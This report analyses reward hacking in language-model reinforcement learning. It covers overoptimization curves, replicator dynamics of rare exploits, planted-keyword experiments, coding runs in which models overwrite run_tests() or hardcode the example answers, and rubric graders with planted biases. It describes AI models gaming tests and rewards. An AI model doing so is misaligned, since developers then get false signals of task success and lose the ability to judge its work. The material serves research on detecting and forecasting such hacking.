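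These conditions are too weak to guarantee the conclusion. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 37th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward, 1 for the top 0.1 percent, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then gives an average true reward of 0.53 with one sample, 0.68 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.63 with 1,000, so there are two turning points. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true reward has at most one peak as proxy reward increases, so that once answers start getting worse they never get better again. That is plausible for many proxies, but a developer would have to check it.

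A single turning point also doesn't rule out a discrete exploit. Suppose the proxy ranks one worthless kind of answer above everything else, and the language model writes it once in 1,000 attempts on average. If that kind of answer has a true reward of 0 and every other answer has a true reward of 1, the average true reward when the proxy picks from n samples is 0.999^n. It falls to 0.9 at 105 samples and to 0.1 at about 2,300. The curve is smooth even though a single exploit causes the entire decline, because each extra sample only slightly raises the chance of finding it.

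Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their theory, an optimizer chooses among answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, and knows about those rewards only through M pairwise comparisons. The largest gain in true reward it can achieve grows roughly as

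√(min(log M, K)),

where K is the KL divergence it may use. While K is the smaller term, the possible gain grows in proportion to √K, which is d, and this accounts for the initial rise that Gao and colleagues saw. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimization risks making the answers worse.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak true reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels were accurate and about 0.95 to 0.96 when they were noisy. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the precise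 formula.

This result also casts doubt on a threshold in the 2022 data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had barely beaten chance, and using larger proxies had not lowered this threshold much. Gao and colleagues suspected the threshold might be peculiar to their setup, and the 2026 results fit one smooth curve from 600 comparisons upward. However, the new law describes the peak, not the shape of the fall after it. Aouad and colleagues also tested it with best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers rather than with reinforcement learning.

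### Many small errors or one large one

Whether reward hacking is usually this gradual depends on how much the smooth curve owes to this kind of proxy.

If a proxy were the true reward plus independent error, and the true reward and the error were both normally distributed, optimizing the proxy would raise the true reward less than the proxy reward but would never lower it. The true reward can fall only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping. Length can increase a few words at a time, so the damage accumulates gradually.

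Averaging over many questions smooths the curve further. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one proxy chose "A sponge" from 10 samples, an answer about a tornado from 100, and one about a pothole from 30,000. The proxy reward rose each time, from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95, but the gold score went from 0.48 to −0.34 to 0.55. Only the average follows the formula. If a policy adopted a hundred small exploits, each suddenly but at a different time, its average true reward would likewise decline in steps too small to notice.

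The gold model may also make hacking look milder than it is. It has the same architecture as the proxies, which were trained on its labels, so both may give high scores to the same bad answers, which would then count as good. Using GPT-4 as the judge, as Rafailov and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since GPT-4 is also a language model.

The 2022 simulations by Pan and colleagues increased the size of the agent, while Gao and colleagues mostly varied the proxy and the amount of optimization. When they compared agents with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly identical. The smallest model that Rafailov and colleagues trained deteriorated soonest. Neither result supports the idea that larger agents hack more, but two or three sizes are too few to reveal or rule out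 a transition.

Policies trained against learned reward models can also fall into fixed patterns. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and saw what they call "pattern collapse". The model settled into uniformly long answers that earned unusually high proxy rewards, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged them better. KL divergence, answer length and text predictability changed markedly as proxy rewards and human judgments diverged. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) list markdown formatting, certain phrases and emojis among the patterns policies exploit.

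Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and suggested that stronger ones might bring "phase changes" that break the trends they had found. Such manipulation is easier when one trick earns the maximum score on every task. This can happen in coding, where a program that tampers with its tests may pass them all.

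## A planted keyword: steady growth that looks like a jump

A rollout either includes test tampering or it doesn't, so training changes the frequency of tampering rather than its degree. If an exploit like this starts out rare, its share of rollouts can stay near zero for most of a run and then rise above half within a couple of dozen steps, even though the pressure toward it stays constant. Researchers at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts model training, tested this directly in the post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). They secretly rewarded a small language model for using a particular word and tracked how quickly the word spread.

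### How training amplifies a rare behavior

In the reinforcement-learning methods now common for language models, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a program or another model scores them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so the next group contains slightly more of whatever earned extra reward.

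Much of this process is choosing among things the model could already do. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that the gains from reinforcement learning can come more from selecting among strategies learned in pretraining than from getting better at a strategy.

Let p be the share of rollouts that contain an exploit, and let s be the extra reward these rollouts earn over the rest. The average reward is then ps above what the other rollouts earn, so the exploit's advantage is s − ps, or s(1 − p). If p grows in proportion to both p itself and this advantage, then

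dp/dt = s p(1 − p).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a fitter type spreads through a population. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives it for a very large population whose members copy successful individuals they meet, and links it to the average update of a simple reinforcement learner.

The log-odds of the exploit change at a rate of dp/dt divided by p(1 − p), which is just s. If p₀ is the starting share and t counts training steps, then

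log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + st.

The log-odds therefore rise in a straight line with slope s. They are zero when p is 50 percent, so the exploit reaches that level after ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/s steps. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.4/s steps, however rare the exploit was at first. With s = 0.2, that rise takes 22 steps. An exploit that starts in one rollout in a thousand reaches 50 percent at step 35, and one that starts in one rollout in a million takes only about twice as long, reaching it at step 69.

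### Slower starts under ordinary gradient ascent

Real training usually starts more slowly than this. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) points out that the replicator equation depends on a particular kind of update. A model gives each behavior a score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each behavior's e^(logit) by the sum of e^(logit) over all behaviors. The replicator equation follows if each logit rises at a rate equal to that behavior's reward, even for behaviors the model almost never tries.

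Ordinary gradient ascent can reinforce only behaviors that appear in the rollouts. A post by the research group Geodesic explains that the average update to a behavior's logit is proportional to its advantage times its probability. With two behaviors, the log-odds of the exploit therefore grow at a rate proportional to s p(1 − p), which is 250 times slower when the exploit's share is 0.1 percent than when it is 50 percent. The two-policy model earlier in this report was trained with a rate proportional to s instead.

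The table compares the two rules for an exploit that starts at 1 percent. The speed of each rule is set so that the exploit reaches 50 percent at step 50.

| Training step | Share of exploits, constant growth in log-odds | Share of exploits, ordinary gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 9% | 2% |
| 40 | 29% | 6% |
| 45 | 39% | 12% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 55 | 61% | 88% |
| 60 | 71% | 94% |

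The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 48 steps under the replicator equation and 12 under ordinary gradient ascent. The right-hand column comes from a smooth equation with a constant reward for the exploit, even though most people would call the rise there a phase transition.

### Rewarding "Tuesday" in stories about a forest

Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. In one set of runs, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and the model earned reward for including a word that the prompt never mentioned, with a different word in each run. A rollout contains the exploit if it contains the word, so detecting the exploit requires no judgment.

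| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% | Average growth in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

A sixth word, "whisper", was already in 84 percent of stories.

If the replicator equation held with the same s for every word, the last column would be constant. It is nearly constant for the two more common words, but it falls by almost half for "ocean" and "copper" and by half again for "Tuesday". The rare words must have grown more slowly at first than the equation predicts. If the log-odds of "Tuesday" rose by 0.22 per step once the word was in 10 percent of stories, the word would have taken about 90 steps to reach 10 percent and only about 10 more to reach 47.7 percent.

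"Tuesday" started at half the rate of "copper" and took more than twice as long, so the waiting time grew faster at the rare end. Prime Intellect describes the relationship between rarity and waiting time as flattening below 1 percent, which fits "ocean" and "copper", which took almost equally long, but not "Tuesday".

Errors in the starting rates can't explain the slow growth. All six rates are multiples of 1/640, to the precision given, so the researchers probably counted words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. Because "Tuesday" appeared only once, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.9 percent. But for "copper" to take 45 steps at a constant s of 0.22, its true starting rate would have had to be about one story in 20,000. At that rate, the chance of finding it in at least two of 640 stories is about one in 2,000.

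Ordinary gradient ascent errs in the opposite direction. The next table shows when each rule predicts the other words will reach 50 percent, with the rule's speed set to match "forgotten".

| Word | Observed steps | Constant s | Ordinary gradient | Normalized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 47 | 27 |
| Ocean | 44 | 24 | 147 | 51 |
| Copper | 45 | 26 | 218 | 62 |
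| Tuesday | Over 100 | 29 | 431 | 88 |

The last column assumes that training divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, as the widely used method GRPO normally does. When only the word makes rewards differ, that standard deviation is s√(p(1 − p)), and the log-odds grow at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This rule roughly matches the overall pattern, but it predicts too slow a rise for "midnight" and "copper" and too fast a rise for "Tuesday". Prime Intellect doesn't say whether it normalized advantages, and other features of training, such as an optimizer that enlarges small gradients, could have a similar effect. Five words are too few to determine the exact rule.

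Chance probably mattered too. If each batch contained 128 stories, "Tuesday" would at first have appeared in about one in five batches, and the others would have given training nothing to reinforce. The word also fits badly into a tale about an ancient forest. As "Tuesday" spread, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and eight other tracked words shifted by more than 5 points. The researchers suggest that the model had moved from atmospheric fairy tales to more specific adventure stories. Rewarding "copper" had almost no side effects, because a forest story can easily include a copper key. "Tuesday" may therefore have started slowly partly because the model had to change the whole story to fit the word in.

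Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no safe rarity threshold" for a hack. The experiment supports this only down to about one rollout in 640, and whether training finds a much rarer exploit depends on the number of rollouts. In 12,800 rollouts (100 batches of 128), a one-in-a-million behavior has about a 1 percent chance of appearing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning campaign of more than 100 million rollouts. If the same behavior were possible on every task, it would appear about 100 times in that campaign even without reinforcement.

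### Competition from the intended task

The forest prompt had no scored requirements, so those runs had no true reward that could fall. In its other runs, Prime Intellect combined the hidden reward with a real task. The model had to write short pieces that passed checks such as using exactly five sentences, avoiding commas and including "energy" at least twice. The reward was

(1 − w) × (task score) + w × (1 if the piece contains "silver", otherwise 0),

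where w sets the weight of the hidden word. The prompts and the hidden reward stayed the same while the researchers changed how the checks counted toward the task score.

| How the checks counted | Task score during training | Steps until half the pieces contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for passing every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
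| Full credit for passing any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the model couldn't improve its task score, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already perfect. Prime Intellect attributes this to the two rewards competing for a limited amount of gradient. That can't be the whole explanation. If the word doesn't affect the task score, the two rewards add up, and the average push toward "silver" is the same however much the task score varies.

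Normalization, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, would supply the missing step. Suppose "silver" adds 0.2 to the reward and appears in 1 percent of pieces. That alone gives the rewards a standard deviation of 0.02. If differences in the task score contribute another 0.08, the total is about 0.082, and dividing by it cuts the push toward "silver" to a quarter of its full strength. Once every piece gets the same task score, the full push returns. The log-odds of a hack could therefore start rising faster mid-run when the model masters the task, or stops improving at it, without any change in the hack itself.

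Adding a rule against the hack also made it spread faster in one case. The researchers told the model to use no word containing the letter "v", which should discourage "silver". But the rule was so hard to follow that the task score leveled off, and the model began earning the hidden reward instead. With a system prompt forbidding any mention of metals, hacking also took off earlier, at step 41 rather than at step 64 without a system prompt. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 53 with that prompt and step 66 without it.

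The post gives no results for repeated seeds, so small differences between these runs mean little. It attributes the 3-billion-parameter model's slower hacking to greater capacity, but without a system prompt, the two models were only two steps apart. A run costs less than a dollar and takes about half an hour, so anyone could repeat the experiment with dozens of seeds. Until someone does, the results rest on a post that a company published to launch a program inviting people to experiment on its platform.

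The runs are better evidence of how a hack spreads than of how much damage it does. When the checks were averaged, the task score rose to 0.95 while "silver" took over, so by the usual definition this was barely reward hacking. The hack was also all-or-nothing by design, whereas a chatbot's answers can get longer a few words at a time.

The share of pieces with "silver" rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. If "near zero" means between 1 and 5 percent, the log-odds grew by 0.15 to 0.23 per step, similar to the rates for "forgotten" and "midnight". Prime Intellect also looked for a signal at the moment of takeoff. In every run that hacked, the variance of the hidden reward among rollouts peaked within two steps of takeoff. The researchers acknowledge that this follows from arithmetic. If a share p of rollouts earns a yes-or-no reward, its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest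 at 50 percent, and they define takeoff as the point where the share passes 50 percent and stays above it. The peak therefore gives no advance warning and isn't evidence of a special threshold.

### From a word to a strategy

The same arithmetic can apply to whole strategies. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies and reinforcement learning as a process that changes their weights. They prove that under ordinary gradient ascent, the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward eventually shrinks toward zero. If several policies tie for the maximum, the one that starts with the most weight keeps increasing its lead.

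To test this, they fine-tuned a Gemma model with a billion parameters to respond to multiple-choice questions as "Alice" or "Bob", each about half the time. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A only. Over five seeds, the probability of Alice rose to about 1, accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 40 to 63 percent, and accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero. The questions were identical apart from their labels, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed. If accuracy on questions labeled B had been the true reward, it would have fallen to zero while the proxy reward rose, because one existing policy replaced another.

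Testing at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token, can also create a false jump. At this setting, a model that gives "Alice" a probability of 49 percent and "Bob" 51 percent always answers as Bob, and a shift of two percentage points makes it always answer as Alice. Barzdukas and colleagues had measured accuracy this way and noticed that it exaggerated small imbalances in their model. In preliminary tests with ordinary random sampling, accuracy on questions labeled A doubled from 30 to 60 percent, in line with the doubling of Alice's probability. A developer who tracks a hack at temperature zero could likewise see no sign of it until it becomes the model's most likely choice, and then see it every time.

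Geodesic considers a case closer to reward hacking. A model can fail at a task and earn 0, attempt it faithfully and earn 0.8 on average, or hack and earn 1. The faithful strategy averages 0.8 because the model can solve only 80 percent of the tasks, while the hack always works. In Geodesic's simulations, a model that starts out rarely hacking learns the faithful strategy first, then shifts toward the hack if training continues.

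A constant advantage is enough to produce this reversal. Suppose 90 percent of rollouts initially fail, almost 10 percent are faithful and 0.01 percent hack, and each step raises a strategy's logit by the reward it earns.

| Training step | Share of hacks | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 29% | 0.86 | 0.57 |
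| 40 | 75% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 96% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Pan and colleagues warned about this pattern, but nothing happens at step 20 or 30 to trigger the collapse. The log-odds of hacking rather than working faithfully rise by 0.2 at every step.

The timing is less predictable when each update uses only a few rollouts. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started from the same probabilities sometimes ended with very different strategies because of chance differences in what they sampled in the first few steps. A hack that appears early by luck gets reinforced early, so hacking can take off at different times in different seeds, or not at all within a run of fixed length, even though the change within each run is gradual.

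Several researchers are trying to turn such arithmetic into a theory of which traits training favors. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is based on how far a pattern of thinking leads to behavior that training reinforces and how likely the pattern was to begin with. These correspond roughly to the slope s and the starting share p₀ in the replicator equation. *Value Dynamics* uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in an average trait to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. For a yes-or-no trait, with reward in place of reproductive success, that covariance is p(1 − p)s, exactly the growth rate in the replicator equation. *Value Dynamics* reports that measurements from the first round of selection predict where a trained value ends up.

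*Physics of RL* drops the assumption that s is constant. In its toy model, a strategy that starts with a lower reward can still win because the AI gets better at it faster, and practice in one training environment can carry over to others. The toy model is meant to explain reward-seeking, in which an AI reasons explicitly about how to earn reward. Because this strategy is general, it can spread from one environment to the next, while a trick that works in only one has to be learned separately. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over. The author admits that the toy model's assumptions are unrealistic. The author also expects existing training runs to be too hard to analyze, and proposes starting instead with simple language-model experiments in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, quantities such as how quickly a strategy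 improves.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a method called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They argue that to address the root cause of misaligned traits, developers need to identify the pressures that make those traits more common. If developers can measure these pressures while a trait is still rare, they can estimate how fast it will spread without waiting for the true reward to fall.

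### Reading a straight line in log-odds

When the log-odds of a hack rise in a straight line, training is steadily reinforcing a behavior the model already had. If the model had suddenly discovered a much better version of the hack, the line would bend or break. The hack rate can still rise quickly. If the log-odds increase by 0.22 per step, the rate goes from 6 to 94 percent in 25 steps.

A straight line also makes early data much more useful for forecasting. Suppose a hack rate rises from 1 to 3 percent in five steps. If the trend continued in percentage points, the rate would take more than 100 further steps to reach 50 percent, but if it continued in log-odds, it would take about 15.

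But even that forecast can put the takeover too late when growth speeds up, as it did for the rare words. In the earlier example of ordinary gradient ascent, the hack rate rises from 1 to 2 percent in the first 25 steps. Extending the log-odds in a straight line from those two measurements would put the takeover at about step 150, but it happens at step 50.

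## Coding loopholes and biased graders: how the date of onset is set

To forecast when a hack will take over, researchers first have to define "taking over". If the hack rate rises smoothly, no single training step marks the onset of hacking, so its date depends on the rule researchers choose. Several groups have tracked hacking closely throughout training, and each dates the onset differently.

### Where to draw the line

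*SimHack* and Prime Intellect both date onset to when half of the rollouts are hacks, though only Prime Intellect requires the share to stay above half. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) requires a hack rate of at least 25 percent at two evaluations in a row, which its coding model reached at about step 164. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) counts a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, so the hack rate needed depends on how well the model does the task. A hack rate of 21 percent is enough if the model solves 20 percent of the problems, but not if it solves 45 percent.

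The choice of rule matters most when hacking grows slowly. For example, one rule might date onset at a hacking rate of 25 percent and another at 50 percent. The log-odds of these rates differ by 1.1, so the two dates are 11 steps apart if the log-odds rise steadily by 0.1 per step, and 275 steps apart if they rise by 0.004.

Rules that use the first crossing also tend to date onset too early, because measured hack rates fluctuate. A typical training step in *SimHack* has 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts. If the underlying hack rate is 50 percent, the standard error of the measured rate is 3 percentage points when all 256 rollouts are independent, but 12.5 points when rollouts for the same prompt always behave alike. The measured rate can therefore reach 50 percent while the underlying rate is still well below it.

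### Two loopholes in programming problems

*SimHack*, a paper from Google Research and the University of Illinois, records 325 runs that trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming exercises from the website LeetCode. The runs include more than 19 million rollouts. In 305 of them, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but doesn't show the function. The model can write its own version, which then replaces the real tests and can accept anything. In the other 20 runs, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a program that passes only those earns full reward. With either loophole, a successful hack earns the same reward as an honest solution.

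The researchers labeled every rollout as correct, hacking or other, and these labels involve cutoffs too. With the run_tests() loophole, a correct program that comes with deliberately weak tests counts as a hack, so a hack rate of 50 percent doesn't mean half the programs are wrong. With the visible examples, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every hidden test. If it passes even one hidden test, it goes into the "other" category. Looser or stricter labels would move the whole curve and therefore change the date of onset.

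### A simulator with no switch in it

To predict onset before training begins, the researchers built a simulator that tracks the model's behavior rather than its parameters. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, hacking, or "other". The starting probabilities come from sampling the untrained model, which the researchers did 1,024 times per prompt for the run_tests() loophole, or about a million times in all. The simulator converts these probabilities into two logits, log(correct/other) and log(hacking/other).

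At each simulated step, it takes the prompts that the training recipe schedules and draws random outcomes for them using the current probabilities. It then gives each outcome a normalized advantage, as in GRPO. These advantages change the logits of all the prompts, including those not in the batch. If Δ is how far a logit has moved since the start and η is the learning rate, the basic update is

Δ_new = Δ + η(AΔ + b).

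The simulator calculates the numbers A and b from the outcomes it has just drawn and from learned estimates of how strongly each behavior on one prompt influences each behavior on another. A hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on hundreds of others. The simulator then turns the new logits back into probabilities and starts the next step. The full version also averages each update with earlier ones. Because the draws are random, the simulation is run 100 times to get a range of onset dates.

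The advantages help explain why problem difficulty matters. If one of 16 rollouts hacks and the other 15 fail, the hack's advantage is 3.9, compared with only 0.9 if eight of the others solve the problem honestly. Training therefore reinforces hacks much more strongly on problems that the model can't solve. In the real runs, hacking began sooner when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, and few honest solutions compete with hacks on those problems.

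### How well it predicted onset

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe. They used it to predict onset for the larger model under eight recipes, which varied the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of the prompts. They trained the larger model ten times with each recipe, repeatedly split those ten runs at random into two groups of five, and used the median onset of one group as the target. The simulator's prediction missed the target by 11.3 percent on average, while the median of the other five runs missed it by 23.5 percent. The simulator also ranked the recipes better than the other five runs did, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

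For one recipe, with a low learning rate, the simulator and the five real runs both had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because none of the recipe's runs reached a hack rate of 50 percent, and the researchers set the onset of such runs to the last training step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 percent for the simulator and 26.9 percent for the five real runs.

A simulation can beat real training here mostly because onset varies so much by chance. Two groups of five runs with the same model and recipe had median onsets that differed by 27 percent on average. The difference was 9 percent for the recipe that put easy problems first and 45 percent for the one that put the most hackable problems last. If onsets are normally distributed, the average difference implies a standard deviation between individual runs of about 40 percent of the median. With a median onset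 at step 100, runs would often reach onset before step 60 or after step 140.

This variation also limits how accurate any forecast can appear. A forecast that matched the median of all ten runs would still miss the median of each group of five by roughly half the difference between the groups, or about 13 percent. The simulator did about that well, so a better method could score only slightly higher on this test. The simulator was barely better than five real runs at predicting the early end of the range, which matters most to a developer who wants to stop in time. Its loss on the 20th percentile of onset was 7.9 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for the five real runs.

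The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems, then trained real models on them. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average than under four standard orderings, although the reward and the loophole were the same, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it. This supports Prime Intellect's view that reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. A collapse at step 150, for example, doesn't reveal a critical level of training for that model, because presenting the same problems in a different order could delay the collapse to nearly step 300.

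### What a good forecast leaves open

These results are good evidence against the claim that hacking starts without warning. Ten runs of the smaller model used about as much computing as three of the larger one, and they were enough to predict roughly when the larger model would start hacking. The prediction required the smaller model to have already hacked in the same way on the same set of problems, so it would not have been possible for a loophole that only the larger model could find.

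The simulator also shows that steep curves don't require a discontinuity. Its update rule is the same at every hack rate, yet the simulated runs broadly follow the real ones, including the takeover. As with the replicator equation, repeated small changes to logits are enough. But the simulator can't start from a probability of zero, so the researchers gave hacking a small positive probability on prompts where the untrained model never hacked. Because the hack is already present at the start of the simulation, the simulator can't be used to test whether training ever creates one from nothing.

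A smooth simulation also doesn't show that the policy kept behaving in the same way, since fake tests can gradually replace honest solutions. The three labels can also hide changes within a category. With the visible examples, many early programs that passed only the examples were failed attempts at a solution. Programs with the example answers written into them were much rarer at first but eventually dominated training. A curve of the overall hack rate would not show this change in strategy.

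### A grader with a planted weakness

Programs can check whether code passes its tests, but many tasks have no such check. For those, developers often have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment in which the grader has a known weakness. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, which gives the clean reward. A second judge adds 0.5 if the answer contains a planted feature, such as a particular word, a friendly closing phrase, self-praise or a three-part format. The model trains on the sum of the clean reward and any bonus.

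Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In those six, the clean reward leveled off or fell while the proxy reward kept rising. All six models also did worse on the benchmark closest to their training task than a model trained without the bonus.

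The researchers dated onset using two measures: the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, according to fixed text patterns. They averaged each measure over five steps to reduce noise, then looked for the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. They did this for every pairing of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four share thresholds (15, 20, 25 and 30 percent), which gave 12 candidate dates. They took the most frequent date as the onset, choosing the earlier one in a tie, and also reported the full range.

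| Run | Onset | Range of the 12 dates | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| HealthBench, friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

The choice of thresholds hardly changes the onset date in four runs, but in the format run it moves the date by 142 steps. In the HealthBench run with particular words, the shortcut was in most of the top-scoring answers fewer than 142 steps after training began. In every run, the most frequent date is the earliest or within one step of it, so where the range is wide, the single date marks the beginning of a long rise.

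Even this range understates the effect of the rule. The reward gap is continuous, but because the proxy is the clean reward plus a fixed bonus, the gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus. Its thresholds correspond to 16, 20 and 24 percent of answers, all on the lower part of the curve. The rule doesn't depend on whether the clean reward has stopped improving, so it marks when the shortcut spreads rather than when it does damage.

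The shortcut can be much more common among top-scoring answers than among all answers, because the bonus for using it lifts answers into the top group. Suppose 10 percent of answers contain the shortcut, and an answer has a 10 percent chance of reaching the top group on merit and a 60 percent chance with the bonus. If the shortcut is unrelated to quality, 40 percent of the top group will contain it. In the format run, a smoothed version of the shortcut's share among top-scoring answers reached 20 percent at step 171. Someone who used that measure alone would have dated onset 130 steps earlier than Wang and colleagues did.

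### Fast and slow growth under the same rule

The differences in width are evidence that some transitions really are sharper than others, since the model, training method and dating rule were the same throughout. The researchers also timed the rise in two of the settings. In the HealthBench run with particular words, the share of answers with the shortcut reached 20 percent at step 93, 40 percent at step 103 and 60 percent at step 111. In log-odds, this rise is nearly a straight line, with a slope of 0.1 per step. In the format run, the share took 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, an average slope of about 0.004. The first hack spread roughly 25 times faster than the second, but both rises were continuous.

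Wang and colleagues attribute the slow growth to the difficulty of the format. When they asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the format in 66 percent of attempts and each of the other three features in at least 95 percent. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the format spread, which suggests that the model's skill rather than the incentive limited the growth.

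Other ways of dating onset also show the format run as the gradual one. Six AI agents searched the training logs without access to the clean reward or the reference dates. Their dates ranged from step 76 to step 110 for the fast HealthBench run, and from 121 to 437 for the format run, or 331 to 437 without the earliest date. In an exploratory test on the VerInstruct run with particular words, another agent mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It dated onset to step 631, the end of the run, whereas the reference date is 116. The agent had recognized the hack correctly but mistaken the point where hacking was obvious for the point where it began.

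To check whether people could also recognize the shortcuts, five of the researchers read 120 answers from before, around and after onset in four of the runs. They rated the shortcut in each answer as absent, emerging or dominant, without seeing the training step or the reward. All five gave the same rating to 85 answers, and in all but one of the other 35 they disagreed only between neighboring ratings. This makes it unlikely that the shortcuts are a product of the text patterns. It is weaker evidence about the dates, because the reported results cover agreement between readers rather than how ratings changed at onset. Sixteen of the disagreements were between "absent" and "emerging", the distinction that a date of onset depends on.

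The date of onset may be partly predictable. In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the researchers measured whether answers with the shortcut were more or less likely than others to do the task well. Shortcuts that went with poor answers generally took off later. But when they repeated two of the settings with different bonuses, the pattern mostly reversed. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the format was more closely associated with good answers than the particular words in HealthBench were, yet it took off about 190 steps later. Chance could also account for some of the differences, because there was only one run for each combination of feature, dataset and bonus, and onset varied a lot between seeds in the coding experiments.

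### Would longer training have produced the missing hacks?

In the two CHERRL runs without hacking, the planted features were a friendly closing in VerInstruct and the format in HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that both features were too rare for the model to discover in time, and that much longer training might have produced hacking. This is plausible because a slowly growing hack can look absent for hundreds of steps. The coding recipe that probably never reached onset had a learning rate less than half that of the other recipes, so each step changed the model less.

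Wong and colleagues tested this possibility in a coding environment with the same run_tests() loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B with ten seeds on problems of different difficulty. On the hard set, where the untrained model solved 20 percent of the problems, every run hacked within 400 steps. On an easy set, where it solved 49 percent, only six of the ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. A little of this delay may come from their rule for dating onset, because hacks have to outnumber a larger share of correct answers on easy problems. But if the log-odds of hacking rose by 0.1 per step, raising the required rate from 30 to 40 percent would add only about four steps.

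They then extended all ten runs on the easy set to 800 steps. The hack rate on separate test problems barely changed in any run, and none of the differences were statistically significant. They conclude that training had settled and that the easy problems had prevented some of the hacking rather than delaying it. If so, the same model and loophole can lead to two lasting outcomes depending on the seed, and a low hack rate at step 400 isn't always the start of a slow rise.

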